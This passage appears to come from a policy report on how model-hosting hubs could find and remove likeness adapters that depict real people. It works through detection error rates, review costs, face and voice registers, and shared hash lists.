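Suppose a hub has 500,000 adapters, of which 1,000 depict people in the register. Suppose also that its test flags 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would then flag 950 adapters correctly and 4,990 incorrectly. If the hub deleted every flagged adapter, only 16% of those it deleted would depict people in the register.

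The test has a small error rate, but it still produces thousands of false flags because there are 499 adapters that shouldn't match for every one that should. The table shows what happens if the hub improves the test or has people review the flags.

| Test or review | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95%, with 1% false alarms | 950 | 4,990 | 16% |
| Finds 95%, with 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 499 | 66% |
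| Finds 80%, with 0.1% false alarms | 800 | 499 | 62% |
| Finds 95%, with 0.01% false alarms | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| First test, then reviewers who confirm 95% of correct flags and 1% of false ones | 903 | 50 | 95% |
| First test, then reviewers who confirm 95% of correct flags and 10% of false ones | 903 | 499 | 64% |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because a stricter threshold usually also misses more of the files it should catch. Human review helps a lot if reviewers rarely confirm a false match. But the false matches that reach them are mostly lookalikes, which people also confuse, so the last row may be more realistic than the one above it. At ten minutes each, reviewing 5,940 flags would take 990 hours, or about six months for one full-time reviewer. At the $36 an hour that CCIA assumed for moderators, the review would cost about $36,000.

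No published test comes close to establishing the lower rates in the table. To be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 adapters that shouldn't match and get no false alarms. Qiu and colleagues' specificity test apparently used 51 such adapters and produced one false alarm.

A hub could trust the same test much more when checking a file named in a notice than when searching its whole collection for models of the woman who sent it. Suppose 1,000 women each report a file, and half of them are right that it depicts them. With 95% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, the test would confirm 475 of the correct reports and five of the mistaken ones, so 99% of its confirmations would be right. The share is this high because each woman has already narrowed the search to one file.

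### Registers of faces and voices

To search its collection for models of people who haven't complained, a hub needs to know whose likeness to look for. A register of people who want protection could hold their photographs or, better, only the lists of numbers that the face matcher computes from them. It would protect only people who had joined. In the example above, the 499,000 other adapters would include models of people who weren't in the register, and not flagging those models would be the correct test result even if they were abusive.

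Actors and singers might join a register through their agents. A private woman would have reason to join only if she expected the abuse or already knew about it, and she would have to give the register data about her face. If that data leaked, she couldn't change her face as she would a password. The leak would also reveal who feared such abuse, and anyone with the data could use it to identify people in other photographs. In the EU, data for identifying people by their faces or voices has special legal protection, and a register would normally need each member's explicit consent.

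The hub could instead compute a face for each adapter and let a woman search those faces with a selfie. She wouldn't have to join anything, and the hub could delete her picture after the search. The hub would have to check that she was searching for herself, because a stalker could otherwise use the tool to find models of her. The index would also contain the faces of thousands of people who never agreed to be in it.

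An independent helpline would be better placed to operate either system than a hub that hosts the models. It could run the searches for several hubs and tell each one only which files to review.

Voice models may be easier to test. A voice-conversion model converts any recording into the target's voice, so a reviewer can give it a recording of a standard sentence without finding a trigger word. Software can then compare the result with a registered voice. But all the detection studies described here concern images or text, so the error rates for voice models are unknown.

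### Sharing hashes between hubs

Hubs can share a list of removed files without sharing pictures of anyone's face. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, already does something similar for intimate pictures. An adult selects a picture on her own phone or computer, which computes a hash and sends only that to the service. Participating companies then check pictures on their sites against the hash. For still pictures, the service uses a hash that changes only slightly when the picture is slightly changed, so resized or lightly edited copies can also be matched.

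A list for models could start with exact hashes. When a hub removes a likeness model after a valid notice, it would add the file's hash to the list, and the other hubs would check their existing files and new uploads against it. The woman wouldn't have to download the file or find each copy. Many copies should be easy to match because hubs often copy files from each other automatically, with no reason to alter them. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share this kind of information. In the United States, sharing would have to be voluntary, since even the fingerprint clause in the NO FAKES bill may not cover model files.

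Shared lists also spread mistakes. If one hub wrongly removes a model that a performer made of herself, every other hub on the list may remove it too. Hubs have different rules, so one may ban a file that another allows. Each entry should therefore record why the hub removed the file and whether the person depicted had complained. Hubs could then automatically block files with a verified complaint and review the rest. If an uploader wins an appeal at one hub, the entry should be corrected for all of them.

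The list of hashes shouldn't be public, because people could use it to look for surviving copies. Hubs could later add similarity fingerprints to match altered files, but should send those matches to a reviewer until someone has measured the error rate on real likeness models. Hubs don't need that research to start matching exact hashes, which Civitai already records for the models it hosts.
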